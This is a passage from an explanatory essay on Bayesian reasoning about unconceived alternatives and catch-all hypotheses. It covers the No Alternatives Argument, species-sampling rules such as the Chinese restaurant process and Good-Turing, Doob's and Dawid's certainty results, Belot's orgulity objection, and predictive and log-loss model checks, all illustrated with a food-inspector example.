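### How probable is "something else"?

The catch-all's prior probability is also hard to choose. Savage said that adding "something else" is workable as long as one can believe in good faith that it is rather improbable. When Lindley wrote its probability as ε, the usual symbol for a small number, Barnard remarked that ε could be anything up to 1 and that the choice of letter had "an emotional significance". Lindley said he didn't care what it was, as long as it wasn't 1.

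The history of science is a reason to give "none of the above" a large prior probability. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that at any given time there have been better theories that no scientist had yet thought of. Today's scientists are presumably in the same position, so they should expect some of their theories to have better rivals that nobody has conceived. A physicist convinced by this record could not honestly call "none of the above" improbable.

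Romanovskiy accepts that this gives some basis for a high prior when the question is what matter is fundamentally made of, but doubts that it supports any definite prior elsewhere. For example, historians are still unsure whether syphilis was native to Europe, came from the Americas, or evolved in Europe from an ancestor that came from the Americas. The disease itself is well understood, and the fate of old theories of matter is a poor guide to whether there is a fourth explanation. In everyday life, such as when guessing which restaurant a friend has booked, there may be no relevant record.

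The usual ways of judging a new theory's initial plausibility, such as by its simplicity and scope, don't help much either, because scientists have to know what the theory claims before they can use them. Patrick Maher proposed that people can have opinions about a theory nobody has formulated yet. For example, someone might rather receive a dollar if the next theory in some field is false than if it is true. Romanovskiy replies that it is hard to believe anyone has such opinions about the seventh theory from now, and that a sensible person might refuse every bet on it. He concludes that a fully general approach should leave both the prior and the likelihood of the catch-all indefinite.

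Even a well-founded prior for the catch-all would not determine its likelihood. If the inspector raises the catch-all's prior from 0.01 to 0.5, its posterior is 0.995 when its likelihood is 1/32, but only 0.006 when its likelihood is one in a million. Stanford's record is evidence that somebody will replace today's theories, but we cannot use it to work out how probable a particular experimental result would be if those theories were false.

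### What a failed search for alternatives shows

Evidence can also bear on whether there are other theories to find. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) considers theories that scientists cannot yet test directly, such as string theory. If scientists have searched at length for a rival that fits the existing data and meets the same theoretical requirements, and have found none, their failure can be evidence that few or no rivals exist, and so can support the theory. Physicists used this kind of reasoning to support the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles get their mass, long before they could test it.

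Dawid and colleagues prove that a failed search for alternatives to a theory can raise the probability that the theory is "empirically adequate", meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. We don't know how many alternatives exist, but if there are few, the search is more likely to fail, and scientists are more likely to have already found an adequate theory. The proof assumes that if we already knew the number of alternatives, we would learn nothing more about the theory from the result of the search. It also assumes that the number of alternatives is independent of how difficult the problem is.

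For example, suppose there are either no alternatives or many, with equal probability. The theory is adequate with probability 0.8 if there are none and 0.2 if there are many, so it starts at 0.5. The search is certain to fail if there are no alternatives and has a 40% chance of failing if there are many. After a failed search, the probability that there are no alternatives is

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.71,

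and the probability that the theory is adequate rises to 0.71 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 0.2, or about 0.63.

The argument allows that there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as the agent isn't certain of it. But a failed search also suggests that the problem is too hard for the people working on it. In the example, the 40% might be the average of a 10% chance of failure if the problem is easy and a 70% chance if it is hard. If easy and hard are equally probable at first, the failed search raises the probability that the problem is hard from 0.5 to about 0.61. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search may support this explanation more than it supports the theory, and that the size of the effect depends on each scientist's own probabilities.

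They suggest basing those probabilities on the record of similar theories. If earlier theories in the same research programme repeatedly made correct predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them, and the same may be true of the new theory. This is plausible, although they do not work it out formally. Stanford's cases point the other way, because scientists in those cases also failed to think of alternatives, even though alternatives existed. How strongly a failed search suggests that there are few alternatives therefore depends on whether the current problem is more like those successful research programmes or more like Stanford's cases.

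The argument works because we can say something about how often searches fail when alternatives exist. This gives the catch-all a likelihood for the outcome of the search, but not for other evidence such as Barnard's penny or the inspector's five positive tests.

### Comparing only the explicit hypotheses

The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought that scientists could do without the catch-all. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) quotes a 1990 passage in which he wrote of the "utter intractability" of evaluating it. He proposed comparing only the serious candidates. The marginal probability, which depends on the catch-all's missing likelihood, cancels out of the ratio of two posteriors. In every row of the inspector's table, the careless kitchen is 3.2 million times as probable as the clean one. Abner Shimony had taken a similar view in 1970, when he proposed calculating probabilities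 only within a single investigation.

Ratios are enough for choosing the best of the candidates, as a chemist does when estimating a melting point. But the inspector has to decide whether to close the restaurant, which depends on how probable the careless kitchen is. That probability changes with the likelihood she gives the catch-all, even though the ratio of careless to clean stays the same. If the likelihood is 1, the careless kitchen has a posterior of only 0.016, and closing the restaurant would probably be a mistake. If it is one in a million, the careless kitchen is practically certain.

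The philosopher Deborah Mayo makes three related objections in a commentary on the exchange between Barnard, Savage and Lindley. First, a comparison can favour one hypothesis over another even when there is no good evidence for either. Second, a ratio of 10, 50 or 800 has no fixed meaning from one problem to the next. Third, many people who make such comparisons still give the two hypotheses priors that add up to 1, as though no other hypothesis were possible. Salmon's method doesn't require such priors, so the third problem is avoidable. The first two objections are harder to answer because they follow from using ratios alone.

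### Counting only the most probable alternatives

Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, show that theories in the catch-all can matter even if their combined prior is one in a million. It is therefore not always safe to estimate the catch-all from its most probable members and ignore the rest.

In one thought experiment, an urn contains 10¹⁵ balls, and a series of coin tosses has determined which of 26 theories about its contents is true. Theory A, with a prior of about 1/2, is that every ball is marked A except for one marked Z. Theory B, with a prior of about 1/4, is that every ball is marked B except for one marked Z. The theories continue through the alphabet, with the prior halving each time. The last theory, with a prior of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, is that every ball is marked Z. Somebody draws a ball at random, and it is marked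 Z.

Suppose we estimate the posterior of theory A but leave out the last three theories, whose combined prior is about one in ten million. All the remaining theories give a Z the same probability, 10⁻¹⁵, so the draw doesn't favour any of them and theory A stays at about 0.5. The full calculation includes the last theory, which made a Z certain. The posterior of theory A then drops to about 3 in 100 million. (Fitelson and Thomason print 3 in 10 million, but the probabilities they use give the smaller figure.)

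The estimated probability of a Z, given that theory A is false, differed from the correct value by only about 3 × 10⁻⁸. But it was about thirty million times too small, and this error matters because Bayes' theorem depends on ratios of probabilities.

Fitelson and Thomason's other example is the theory that the Earth is roughly a sphere, with a prior of 0.999999. Suppose every satellite photograph had shown a tetrahedron, a solid with four corners, and every astronaut had reported one. Nobody would have put a tetrahedral Earth on the list of serious alternatives. Even with a prior of one in ten million, it would become more probable than the sphere, whose posterior would drop to about one in a thousand. An estimate that left out the tetrahedron would keep the sphere above 0.9999.

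Fitelson and Thomason conclude that an agent can safely ignore improbable theories only if at least one theory in the calculation gives the evidence a reasonably high probability, or if none of the ignored theories does. The agent can check the first condition, but checking the second is much harder for theories that nobody has thought of. They suspect that scientists faced with a surprising phenomenon often meet neither condition.

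A simple bound makes their point more exact. No likelihood can exceed 1, so if the ignored hypotheses have a combined prior c, and the others have an average likelihood m, the posterior of the ignored hypotheses is at most

c / (c + (1 − c) × m).

In the inspector's case, m is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. If c is 0.01, the bound is 0.98, so she can't ignore the catch-all, but she can if c is one in a million, because the bound is then about 0.006. Whether a prior is small enough to ignore therefore depends on how surprising the evidence is under the explicit hypotheses, so she can't fix what Savage's "very small" means before she has the evidence.

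A small prior on the catch-all gives less protection as the data accumulate. Under a fair coin, any exact sequence of 100 tosses has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. A catch-all with a prior of 10⁻²⁰ could in principle overtake the fair coin, because it includes a sure-thing hypothesis, which gives probability 1 to the sequence that occurred. We don't believe this, because there is equal reason to give a share of that prior to the sure-thing hypothesis for every other sequence. But this is already a judgement about the catch-all's likelihood, which describes how it spreads its probability over the possible data.

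### De Canson's defence

De Canson argues that philosophers have given up on the catch-all too easily. The standard objection is that we can't give a catch-all a probability because we don't know its content and so can't tell how evidence bears on it. She replies that we can know useful things about a proposition without knowing its content in detail.

In her example, somebody who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and considers only that it might be a novel or a collection of poems. If they know that the giver loves experimental literature, they may have good reason to think that the book is something else. The catch-all may even be easier to judge than the explicit options, since they might have no idea whether a novel is more probable than poems. Likewise, a physicist who knows how many past theories failed can be fairly confident that nobody has formulated the right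 theory. An online comment, *How to specially process the special meta-hypothesis ‘all-other-hypotheses’*, similarly argues that people often have relevant information about how probable it is that all their specific hypotheses are false.

De Canson also doubts that there is a clear line between catch-alls and ordinary propositions. Nobody can list every instance of an ordinary category such as "novel", and most people can recognize an instance of a catch-all such as "a book that is neither a novel nor poetry". Someone with no training in physics understands "supersymmetry" no better than "some other theory". Scientists also often find it hard to tell how evidence bears on theories they have formulated in full.

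Her other argument is that the rules of probability already require a catch-all. An agent that assigns a probability to "novel or poems" must also assign one to its negation, unless it takes "novel or poems" to be a necessary truth. That negation, "neither a novel nor poems", is the catch-all. Formally, it is an ordinary negation, like "it will not rain". When the agent learns about short stories, it divides the catch-all into "short stories" and "something else still". On this view, an agent whose awareness grows has learned to draw a new distinction, as when someone learns that poems can be in verse or in prose.

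De Canson is right that a hypothesis is not defective just because it is a catch-all. Some catch-alls have well-known likelihoods. In an example that Romanovskiy takes from Sherrilyn Roush, the explicit hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant, the catch-all is that she is not, and the evidence is a positive pregnancy test. The likelihood of the catch-all is the test's false positive rate. We can measure that rate by testing women who are not pregnant, without listing every possible cause of a false positive.

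But de Canson's defence doesn't supply a likelihood where nobody has made such measurements. In her examples, background knowledge gives the catch-all a prior, but the agent also needs a likelihood to update that prior on detailed evidence. A physicist may be 90% sure that the right theory is still unknown and have no idea how probable a particular reading in a particle detector would be under that theory. The inspector likewise doesn't know how probable her five positive tests would be under the catch-all. De Canson's reply that ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to judge doesn't help either of them. The inspector's two explicit hypotheses gave exact probabilities for every possible set of results, and her difficulty began when she added the catch-all.

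De Canson also leaves open what to do about an agent that sincerely believes its list is complete. Such an agent thinks "novel or poems" covers every possibility, so it has no "something else" that could turn out to include short stories. She treats this as part of an older problem: standard Bayesianism expects agents to recognize every necessary truth and to know which propositions are compatible with each other, though real agents do neither. She may be right, but this doesn't help an inspector who never doubted her test strips.

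## When can an agent give a usable probability to something new?

A naturalist who counts birds on an unexplored island is in a better position than the food inspector. She doesn't know how many species live there or what they look like, but she can still judge how likely the next bird is to belong to a species she hasn't seen. A new species is improbable if her first hundred birds were all gulls, but quite probable if they belonged to sixty different species.

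*Predicting the Unpredictable* (Zabell, 1992) gives the example of a traveller in new terrain who comes across a giant panda. The traveller had no earlier opinion about pandas to revise, but could have had an opinion about whether the next animal would be of a new kind.

### De Morgan's rule

Laplace's rule for heads and tails has a version for any fixed number of outcomes. If there are K possible outcomes and outcome j has occurred nⱼ times in n observations, the probability that it occurs next is

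(nⱼ + 1) / (n + K).

In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan added one more category to Laplace's rule, for species not yet observed. A known species then has probability (nⱼ + 1)/(n + K + 1), and a new one has probability 1/(n + K + 1). Suppose the naturalist knew beforehand only of crows and magpies, and has seen five crows and two magpies. Laplace's rule gives 6/9 for a crow and 3/9 for a magpie. De Morgan's rule gives 6/10 for a crow, 3/10 for a magpie and 1/10 for a new species.

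De Morgan didn't justify the rule, and it is unclear how he meant it to continue once a new species turns up. Zabell shows that drawing balls from an urn can generate the rule's probabilities. The urn starts with one black ball and a ball of a different colour for each known species. Somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random. If it is coloured, they put it back with another of the same colour. If it is black, they put it back with a ball of a new colour. If the agent knows no species at the start, the urn starts with only the black ball. After nine draws it contains ten balls, one of them black, so the probability that the next draw gives a new species is 0.1.

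### Probabilities without names

The urn shows that the rule is consistent, but so are many others. To explain why this one is special, Zabell has the agent ignore the species' names and consider only which observations belong together. If the naturalist has never heard of gulls or terns, she can't assign a probability to "gull, gull, tern" before seeing any birds, but she can assign one to "the first two birds are of the same species and the third is of another".

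Three birds can form five such patterns. With De Morgan's rule and no known species, the probability that all three belong to one species is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The pattern in which all three differ has probability 1/6, and so does each of the three patterns in which exactly two birds match. Those three are equally probable because they differ only in the order of the birds.

Zabell generalizes this symmetry by requiring two ways of grouping the observations to have the same probability whenever their groups have the same sizes. Mathematicians call a random grouping with this property an exchangeable partition. John Kingman proved in 1978 that an agent whose beliefs have this symmetry must reason as if the species occur in fixed but unknown proportions, possibly with some share left over for species that appear only once. Any species the agent sees twice would therefore turn up infinitely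 often if the observations never ended.

The symmetry still allows many rules. To arrive at De Morgan's, we can follow Kingman in starting with K possible kinds and letting K grow. Give each kind a starting weight of a/K, so that the total is a. The probability that the next observation is of kind j is then

(nⱼ + a/K) / (n + a).

If the agent has seen k kinds so far, the other K − k kinds together have probability

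(K − k) × (a/K) / (n + a) = a(1 − k/K) / (n + a).

As K grows without limit, k/K and a/K both shrink to zero. A known kind then has probability nⱼ/(n + a), and the probability of a new kind is

a / (n + a).

With a = 1 and n = 9, this is 0.1, as in the urn. The probability of any one unseen kind shrinks to zero, but their combined probability doesn't, so the agent can give a positive probability to seeing something new without giving one to any particular unseen kind.

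Probability theorists call this rule the Chinese restaurant process. In one description of it, customers enter a restaurant one by one. Each joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or sits at an empty table with probability a/(n + a), where n is the number of customers already seated.

### Does it matter how many kinds have turned up?

In this formula, the probability of a new kind depends only on the number of observations. A naturalist who has seen nine birds of one species gives a new species the same probability as one who has seen nine birds of nine different species, which seems wrong. Zabell describes the prior behind the formula as the canonical one for ignorance. But he also remarks that any restriction beyond symmetry assumes something about the categories, and the assumption in this formula is a strong one.

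An agent can weaken the assumption by treating the value of a as uncertain. The probability of seeing nine different species in nine observations is 1/362,880 if a is 1 and about 0.057 if a is 10. An agent that started with equal priors on the two values would become almost certain that a is 10, and would raise its probability that the next observation is a tenth species to about 0.53.

Another option is a rule with a second parameter, b, which is at least 0 and less than 1. In Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, the probability of a new kind under this rule is

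(a + b × k) / (n + a),

and a known kind has probability (nⱼ − b)/(n + a). Each new kind therefore makes further new kinds more probable. Schipper derives the rule from the symmetry of partitions and three further conditions. The agent rules out no pattern in advance. Its probability for a known kind depends only on n and on how often that kind has occurred, and its probability for a new kind depends only on n and k. If we also require the probability of a new kind to ignore k, then b is 0 and we are back to the Chinese restaurant process.

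Alan Turing found an estimate that needs no prior at all, while breaking codes during the Second World War. His statistical assistant was I. J. Good, who later suggested conditional bets to Barnard. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, developed Turing's idea into methods that assume virtually nothing about the population. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation is of a new kind is

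(number of kinds seen exactly once) / n.

This is reasonable because an observation picked at random from the n is new compared with the others only if its kind occurred once in the sample. The share of such observations therefore estimates how often an observation is new, which Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet call the "missing mass".

| Nine observations | Chinese restaurant process, a = 1 | Two-parameter rule, a = 1 and b = 1/2 | Good-Turing |
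|---|---|---|---|
| One kind, nine times | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Five kinds, seen 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Nine kinds, once each | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1 |

The Good-Turing estimate gives a sensible value for the middle sample, but nine observations can't justify the 0 or the 1 in the other rows. The estimate is more trustworthy with large samples. Zabell mentions that statisticians have used methods of this kind to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew, and to test whether he wrote a newly discovered poem. Good and Toulmin, in *The Number of New Species, and the Increase in Population Coverage*, estimate what a second sample will contain, and find that the estimate is generally useless unless modified when the second sample is more than twice as large as the first.

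### What a new kind would look like

These rules predict when something new will appear, but not what it will look like. An agent that also has to recognize a new kind from noisy data needs to know how probable the data would be if it came from a new kind.

An agent can do this with a base distribution, which assigns probabilities to the properties a new kind might have. *Prediction rules for exchangeable sequences related to species sampling* (Hansen and Pitman, 2000) studies rules under which the next value either repeats an earlier one or is drawn from a fixed distribution of this sort. In a Dirichlet process mixture, these values are hidden. Each describes a cluster, such as the average wing length of a species, and the observations vary around it. The Chinese restaurant process gives the prior probability that an observation belongs to a new cluster, and the base distribution is used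 to calculate the observation's likelihood if it does.

Suppose the naturalist has measured nine birds, all of one species, whose wings average 90 millimetres with a standard deviation of 5. She assumes that any other species has the same spread, and that its average could lie anywhere from 50 to 150 millimetres with equal probability. The tenth bird has a wing of 113.75 millimetres. A bell curve centred on 90 gives that length a density of about 10⁻⁶ per millimetre. A new species gives it a density of about 0.01, because the base distribution spreads its probability over 100 millimetres. With a = 1, the probability that the bird belongs to a new species is

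0.1 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.999.

She is now 99.9% sure that she has found a species she had never heard of, and she can learn about it in the usual way. If the eleventh bird measures 115 millimetres, she assigns a probability of about 0.85 to it being the same species as the tenth, and most of the rest to it being a third species.

Each cluster is a hypothesis about how some of the data arise, so this agent does add hypotheses as it goes along. It has a working version of "none of the above", but only because the base distribution specified in advance what the new clusters might be like. The probability it gives to a new cluster depends on the details of that distribution. If she had spread the possible averages over a million millimetres, the density for a new species would have been 10⁻⁶, and the probability that the tenth bird was new would have stayed at 0.1.

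The agent still can't learn anything outside the family that the base distribution covers. If a species on the island has wings averaging 200 millimetres, the naturalist will conclude that the average is just under 150, however many of these birds she measures. She could avoid this with a wider range, and with clusters of adjustable width she could approximate almost any distribution of wing lengths. But her predictions still wouldn't depend on the order in which she had seen the birds. If two species came to a feeder in strict alternation, she would keep giving each about an even chance of coming next.

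The food inspector could use the same model. Suppose she has identified nine careless kitchens and assumes that the infection rate in a new kind of kitchen is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Five positive tests then have probability 1/6 if the kitchen is of a new kind and 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ if it is careless. With a = 1, she becomes 98% sure that the kitchen is of a new kind. But if the test strips are contaminated, the kitchen may be spotless, and her model has no cluster for that case.

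### Are theories like species?

If new theories turned up the way new species do, scientists could use these rules to give a probability to a theory nobody has thought of. Schipper suggests that a funding agency could treat research this way. The agency can judge how often a project leads to something new, even though it can't name the discoveries in advance. This requires the projects to be similar enough for their order not to matter. Schipper admits that every successful inventor will call their invention unique, and that the world is no longer the same after some discoveries. To the agency, though, laboratories look much alike, and even inventors have a daily routine that occasionally leads to a discovery.

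That is a reasonable defence for counting discoveries. It works less well for theories, because a naturalist sees the same species repeatedly, while scientists don't normally discover the same theory twice. If every theory in a field has appeared exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate gives a probability of 1 that the next one will be new. That is true, but it doesn't help us judge whether a better theory exists, because the estimate covers only the next draw.

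Some events in the history of science do repeat, such as scientists accepting a theory. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* presents Stanford's argument as a generalization from occasions when scientists overlooked a relevant alternative to the theory they accepted. If this happened on four out of four occasions, Laplace's rule would give a probability of 5/6 that it happens on the next. But the occasions may not be alike. The blog post *Losing My Religion. The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* reports an objection by the philosopher Stathis Psillos that theories become more precise and pass more severe tests as a science grows, so earlier theories may be a poor guide to later ones. The post also remarks that Newton could not have conceived of general relativity. So the order of theories matters, whereas a naturalist could have met the gull and the tern in either order.

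The supply of theories may also run out. *New objections to the problem of unconceived alternatives* argues that if the space of possible theories is bounded, pessimists need to justify their view that scientists probably haven't exhausted it. In the formula with K kinds, the probability of a new kind drops to zero once the agent has seen all K. The Chinese restaurant process assumes that the kinds never run out. With a = 1, the agent expects only about five kinds in its first hundred observations and about fourteen in its first million, but the number has no upper limit. Schipper counts this as a weakness, since the agent has to believe from the start that it will meet infinitely many new kinds. The model therefore can't describe someone who starts out sure that there is nothing new to find.

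The biggest difference is that there is no accepted base distribution for theories. The economist Ulrich Witt objected that such models cover only the mildest kind of novelty. Schipper replies that the models describe when novelties occur, but not what those novelties mean. Such models therefore can't supply the likelihood that the general catch-all lacked.

Narrower fields have a base distribution. A microbiologist who studies infections can expect new strains of bacteria and say roughly what their genomes will look like, because she knows how the genomes of related strains vary. When an unfamiliar genome turns up, she can compare the hypothesis that it belongs to a new strain with the hypotheses that it belongs to a known one. But a distribution over genomes would not have led her to the cause of scrapie, a brain disease of sheep that biologists traced to a misfolded protein, which has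 no genome.

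## How can an agent tell that none of its hypotheses is right?

After five positive tests, the inspector was 99.99997% sure that the kitchen was careless, and nothing in her posterior indicated that her strips might be contaminated. She couldn't have got a warning from her prior either, because an agent that follows Bayes' theorem is certain, before it sees any data, that enough data will lead it to the truth.

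### Certain of success

Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, state a version of this theorem, which the mathematician Joseph Doob published in 1953. Suppose an agent watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. Let H be any claim that the complete sequence would settle, such as "the long-run share of 1s is above one half", and write hₙ for the first n symbols. Then

P( P(H | hₙ) approaches 1 if H is true and 0 if H is false ) = 1.

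The outer P is the agent's own prior. There may be sequences on which the agent never finds out whether H is true, or becomes certain of the wrong answer. These sequences make up its "failure set" for H, and the theorem implies only that the agent assigns this set probability zero.

The inspector's prior makes her certain that, if she tested dishes forever, the share of positives would settle at either 0.01 or 0.2 and she would learn which. With contaminated strips, the share is 1. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee excludes outcomes to which she gave probability zero, including this one.

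Gong and colleagues call a sequence deceptive if it makes the agent certain of a falsehood. For example, an agent with a uniform prior over a coin's bias is certain that the share of 1s will settle on some value. But a device could print one 1, then two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The share of 1s would then swing between about one third and two thirds forever. The agent's prior gives every finite beginning of this sequence positive probability, so the agent can update on each symbol, and it remains certain that the share will settle. Gong and colleagues stress that the agent can't distinguish this certainty from certainty about something true.

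### A forecaster's view of its own record

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid (not the Dawid who co-wrote *The No Alternatives Argument*) proved a similar result about forecasts in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which he gave a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Dawid's theorem is more general and covers any infinite series of days picked by a rule that uses only what the forecaster knows beforehand. The forecaster must be certain that the gap between the share of those days with rain and his average forecast for them will shrink to zero in the long run.

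His record can't reduce this certainty. Suppose that each evening he names a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not. He gives a probability of less than one in a billion to the maximum exceeding the temperature he named on at least 80 of the next 100 days. If this happens anyway, he takes those 100 days into account when he names the next temperature, and by definition he gives an even chance that the next day's maximum will exceed it.

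Dawid argues that it is incoherent for such a forecaster to correct himself, though doing so seems sensible. Suppose it rained on only 20% of the days for which he said 30%, so he decides to say 20% the next time he is inclined to say 30%. He would then be giving two probabilities to the same event on the same information, because the 30% was supposed to reflect everything he knew, including his record.

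Dawid found the result uncomfortable, since real forecasters are rarely well calibrated and no realistic one would trust his own calibration that far. Oakes (1985) proved that no prior is "self-calibrating" in a sense Dawid had defined. No forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence. If it snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below one half, as in Putnam's construction, then the frequency of snow is 100% on days with forecasts below one half and zero on all other days.

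### Belot's charge of immodesty

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that this certainty is a defect in Bayesianism as a theory of rationality ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). He considers an agent that watches a sequence of 0s and 1s and wants to know whether it is periodic, meaning that it repeats one block forever. Every finite beginning fits both answers, so an agent that is open-minded in Belot's sense never settles on one for good. Whatever it has seen, some continuations would raise its probability for "periodic" to at least one half, and others would lower it below one half.

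Anyone who knows the agent's prior can make it switch forever between thinking a sequence is probably periodic and thinking it probably isn't. They show the agent a repeating pattern until it favors "periodic", break the pattern until it changes its mind, and then start repeating again.

Belot proves that such sequences are typical in a topological sense. In a game that illustrates this, two players build a sequence by taking turns to add as many symbols as they like. Whatever the first player does, the second can make the agent switch endlessly. Any other open-minded method also fails on typical sequences, so Belot doesn't blame Bayesians for failing. He objects that the Bayesian agent gives probability zero to failing. Someone who chose a prior for this problem and also gave failure a positive probability would be incoherent.

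One reply is that topological typicality is a poor guide to belief. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues take Belot to require that agents take typical sets seriously, and object that this would force extreme opinions about long-run shares. The sequences in which the share of 1s keeps swinging arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 form a typical set, so on the strictest version of the requirement, everyone would have to be certain of such swings. They propose instead that modest scientists let new facts settle their disputes.

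Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, think this misses Belot's point. They agree that nobody should have to give positive probability to every typical set, because this would rule out believing that a coin is fair. An agent with that belief is certain that the share of heads will settle at one half, and the set of sequences in which it does is topologically small. But Belot needs only the weaker premise that an agent may sometimes doubt its own success, which standard Bayesianism forbids.

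In 2016 the philosopher Adam Elga showed that an agent can have such doubt if it gives up countable additivity, which Doob's theorem assumes. This rule says that, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Bruno de Finetti had rejected the rule because it rules out a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. The tickets' equal probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity, never to one. An agent that applies the rule only to finite lists can consider the lottery fair, and it can also give positive probability to its own failure. Nielsen and Stewart extended Elga's result to a large class of priors.

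Gong and colleagues object that "certainty is certainty, full stop", because the modesty of such priors has no effect on what the agent later believes or does. One such prior mixes two opinions in equal parts. The first is a uniform prior over a coin's bias. The second is certain that the share of 1s swings between 0 and 1 forever. It is also certain of every finite beginning of one particular sequence but gives the whole sequence probability zero, which is possible only without countable additivity. Once the data depart from that sequence, the agent gives the second opinion no weight and becomes certain that the share does not swing forever. Yet its own prior gave a 50% chance that the share would swing forever and that the agent would become certain it does not.

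Belot's problem arises only for some questions. If finitely many observations would settle a question, the failure set is empty. In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando identifies several wider classes of problems in which learning the truth is topologically typical, but also shows that every sufficiently complex class contains problems in which failure is typical. The philosopher Simon Huttegger would avoid distinctions that take infinitely many observations to draw. The inspector has five dishes, so what happens in an endless sequence matters little to her. The objection from Gong and colleagues matters more, because setting aside some probability for being wrong is useless to her unless some possible result would make her act on it.

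### Comparing the data with the predictions

The inspector can get a warning by checking how unusual her results would be if her assumptions were right. Bayes' theorem doesn't include this check.

The statistician George Box proposed a test of this kind in 1980, now called a prior predictive check. Every possible data set has a marginal probability that can be calculated before any data arrive. Box's check adds up the probabilities of all data sets at least as improbable as the one observed. For the inspector, five positives is the least probable of the 32 possible results, so the total is its own marginal probability, 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Either she has seen an event with about a one-in-six-thousand chance of happening, or one of her assumptions is false.

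A posterior predictive check uses the updated probabilities instead. The agent uses its posterior to predict what a repeat of the experiment would produce, then compares those predictions with the real data. The inspector is now almost certain that the kitchen is careless, so her probability of getting five positives from another five dishes is about 0.00032. It is odd for data to convince her of a hypothesis that makes the same data so unlikely to happen again.

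The two checks can disagree. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.999 to a coin being fair and 0.001 to its having a bias of 0.7, and then sees 70 heads in 100 tosses. Its prior probability of at least 70 heads was only about 0.0006, so the prior check fails. But the data raise the probability of the 0.7 bias to about 0.79, and the updated agent gives at least 70 heads a probability of about 0.43. The posterior check passes because the 0.7 hypothesis fits the data well. A failed prior check may only mean that a hypothesis the agent considered improbable is true, so the posterior check is better suited to detecting that none of the hypotheses is right.

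The weakness of a posterior predictive check is that it uses the same data twice, to fit the hypotheses and to test them. An agent with a uniform prior over a coin's bias will learn the share of heads from any data, so the data it simulates will always have about the right number of heads. If the real data alternate between heads and tails, the agent must check something it hasn't fitted, such as how often the outcome changes. A sequence of 100 alternating outcomes has 99 changes, while a coin of any fixed bias would produce at most about 50 on average.

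Dawid describes a version of this check based on calibration. Laplace's rule is well calibrated on the alternating sequence as a whole, since its forecasts approach one half and half the symbols are 1s. Its forecasts for the symbols that follow a 1 also average about one half, but none of those symbols is a 1. If the agent's hypotheses included the truth, this gap between forecasts and frequency would almost certainly disappear in the long run, so a lasting gap discredits the whole set of hypotheses. The theorem that made the forecaster confident of his calibration therefore also gives others many tests that he could fail.

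Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), argue that such checks, which test the prior along with the model's other assumptions, are not Bayesian updates. They treat Bayes' theorem as a way of calculating inside a model, and the decision to reject the model as a step outside it. They compare rejecting a model to refuting a theory, which is how Karl Popper thought scientists learn.

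The inspector's probability that the kitchen is either clean or careless was 1 before the first test and is still 1 after the fifth, and conditionalization can't lower it. If she rejects both hypotheses, she must use some other rule.

### The log-loss check

An agent can check any hypothesis that gives probabilities by forecasting with it and comparing the actual log loss with the loss we should expect if the hypothesis is true. We can calculate both the expected loss and how much the loss should vary.

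In a careless kitchen, each dish has a loss of −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats, if it tests positive and −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats, if it tests negative. The expected loss is

0.2 × 1.61 + 0.8 × 0.22 ≈ 0.50 nats per dish,

or about 2.5 nats for five dishes. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the total typically strays from its average, is about 1.2 nats. Five positives give a loss of 5 × 1.61, or about 8.0 nats.

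| Hypothesis | Expected loss if true | Standard deviation | Actual loss | Standard deviations above expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean kitchen | 0.28 | 1.02 | 23.0 | 22 |
| Careless kitchen | 2.50 | 1.24 | 8.0 | 4.5 |

Bayes' theorem uses only the fourth column, where the careless kitchen does much better. The last column shows that both hypotheses did far worse than expected if they were true. She could have noticed this after three positives, when she was 99.99% sure of a careless kitchen even though the probability of three out of three in such a kitchen was only 0.008.

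The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has a fictional teacher tell students who ask about hypotheses they haven't considered to check whether all their current hypotheses are scoring lower than they would be expected to if true. A low score for just one hypothesis isn't enough, because if another scores about as well as it should, ordinary updating will move belief to that one.

The check also works for the agent that considered only biases of 0.4 and 0.7 for a fair coin. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, this agent is almost certain that the bias is 0.4. If it were, the agent's loss should be about 673 nats, with a standard deviation of about 6, but the actual loss is about 714. The gap for 0.7 is larger, at nearly 14 standard deviations.

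The log-loss check can miss a false hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that a coin is fair, the loss is ln 2 on every toss, whichever way the coin lands, so the total always equals the expected loss and even a thousand heads in a row would pass. We have to check something else, such as the number of heads. For other hypotheses, a loss far below expectation is also a warning, because a false hypothesis can have a lower loss than expected if the data consist mostly of outcomes it made probable.

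### What a check can miss

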